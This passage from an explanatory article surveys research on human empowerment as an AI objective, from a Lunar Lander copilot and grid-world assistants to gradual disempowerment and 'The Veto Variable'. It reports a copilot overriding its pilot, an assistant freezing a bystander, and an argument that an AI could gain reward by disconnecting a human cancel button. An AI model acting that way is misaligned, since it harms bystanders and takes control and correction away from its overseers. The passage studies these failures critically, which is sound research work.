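Guessing the person's goal was faster if the robot had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. With a long or wrong list, the robot sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, so neither of them moved. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this deadlock, but the person took more steps to reach the goal.

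Du and colleagues also tested 20 people in Lunar Lander, a game in which a person and an AI copilot steer the same spacecraft. The copilot's reward was:

reward = task reward + weight × estimate of empowerment

Calculating real empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers instead used the spread of the spacecraft's final positions after ten random sequences of actions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus. The copilot learned to slow the craft and keep it steady, which made it easier for the person to control.

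When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because hovering keeps more options open than landing. The same problem could arise with any commitment a person wants to make, such as signing a lease. The spread of final positions is also only a rough measure of the pilot's control, because random gusts of wind would widen the spread without giving the pilot more control.

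*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends empowerment to language models. It trains a coding assistant to complete text only for as long as the text is predictable to another model, so the assistant writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person. This should suit experienced programmers, but beginners may need practice writing the code that the assistant takes over. Du and colleagues' calculation has a related weakness. It measures what the controls can do, not how well the person can use them, so a pilot who had forgotten how to fly would have as much empowerment as before.

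### Whose influence?

Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, and then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant lowered it, over 100 layouts per row:

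| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues think the assistant trained to infer goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed the bystander would keep moving when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. A more capable assistant can therefore be better for bystanders if it has a suitable objective.

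These rates don't measure how often the assistant actively harms the bystander. An assistant that acts at random may free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained one can count as disempowering just for leaving a box where it was. This happened in one of the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely. A comparison with no assistant at all would show how often the trained assistant left the bystander worse off.

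Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and there may be no objectively right one.

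*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a more general objective, which combines the power of many people, now and in the future, according to principles of fairness. It also uses a model of what people know, what they expect of each other and how well they reason. If the model is accurate, this could fix the problem of the pilot who has forgotten how to fly. But designers would still have to decide how much of one person's power to give up for another's.

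### Could a whole society become the weaker partner?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. As machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, that need fades and people gradually lose influence, even if no AI seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction. They also think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss.

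The argument resembles the results on substitutable tasks. In both cases, participants lose their place because the system can do as well without them, even if nobody intends it. *Who's in Charge?* describes one way this could happen. Teams of people and AI might produce work that doesn't reflect human values and still outcompete people working alone, because the teams are more efficient or capable.

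But an idle agent still receives the full shared reward. The soccer player who never shoots gets as much for each goal as the one who scores it, and idleness doesn't change what counts as a goal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people who are no longer needed also lose their influence over what the system is for, so its later successes may not benefit them. Training experiments can show that a strong partner displaces a weak one's work, but not that institutions would then stop serving the people they had displaced.

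The claim that participation is the *only* thing keeping institutions in line also seems too strong. Many countries spend a lot on retired people. Retired people do have some power, because they can vote and workers expect to retire one day. But their position suggests that laws and customs can protect people whose work an economy doesn't need, at least while it still needs other people's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, including this one, because they depend, explicitly or implicitly, on AI progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because building AI takes reliable power, working supply chains and fairly stable governments, and a society that was losing control of its institutions might have trouble maintaining them.

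*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the same outcome doesn't require competition. A single AI that sincerely pursued human welfare could leave people with formal authority that had no real force, because its objective would give little weight to their ability to overrule it. This case is much closer to a shared reward than a society of competing firms is. Suppose the person in the office-supply game had a button that cancelled the robot's order, and pressed it by mistake once in fifty times. Once the robot knew θ, the button would reduce each one's reward by about 1.4 units on average, so disconnecting it would raise both their rewards. The reasons to keep it would be that the robot might be wrong about θ, or that the person values being able to say no and the reward doesn't include that.
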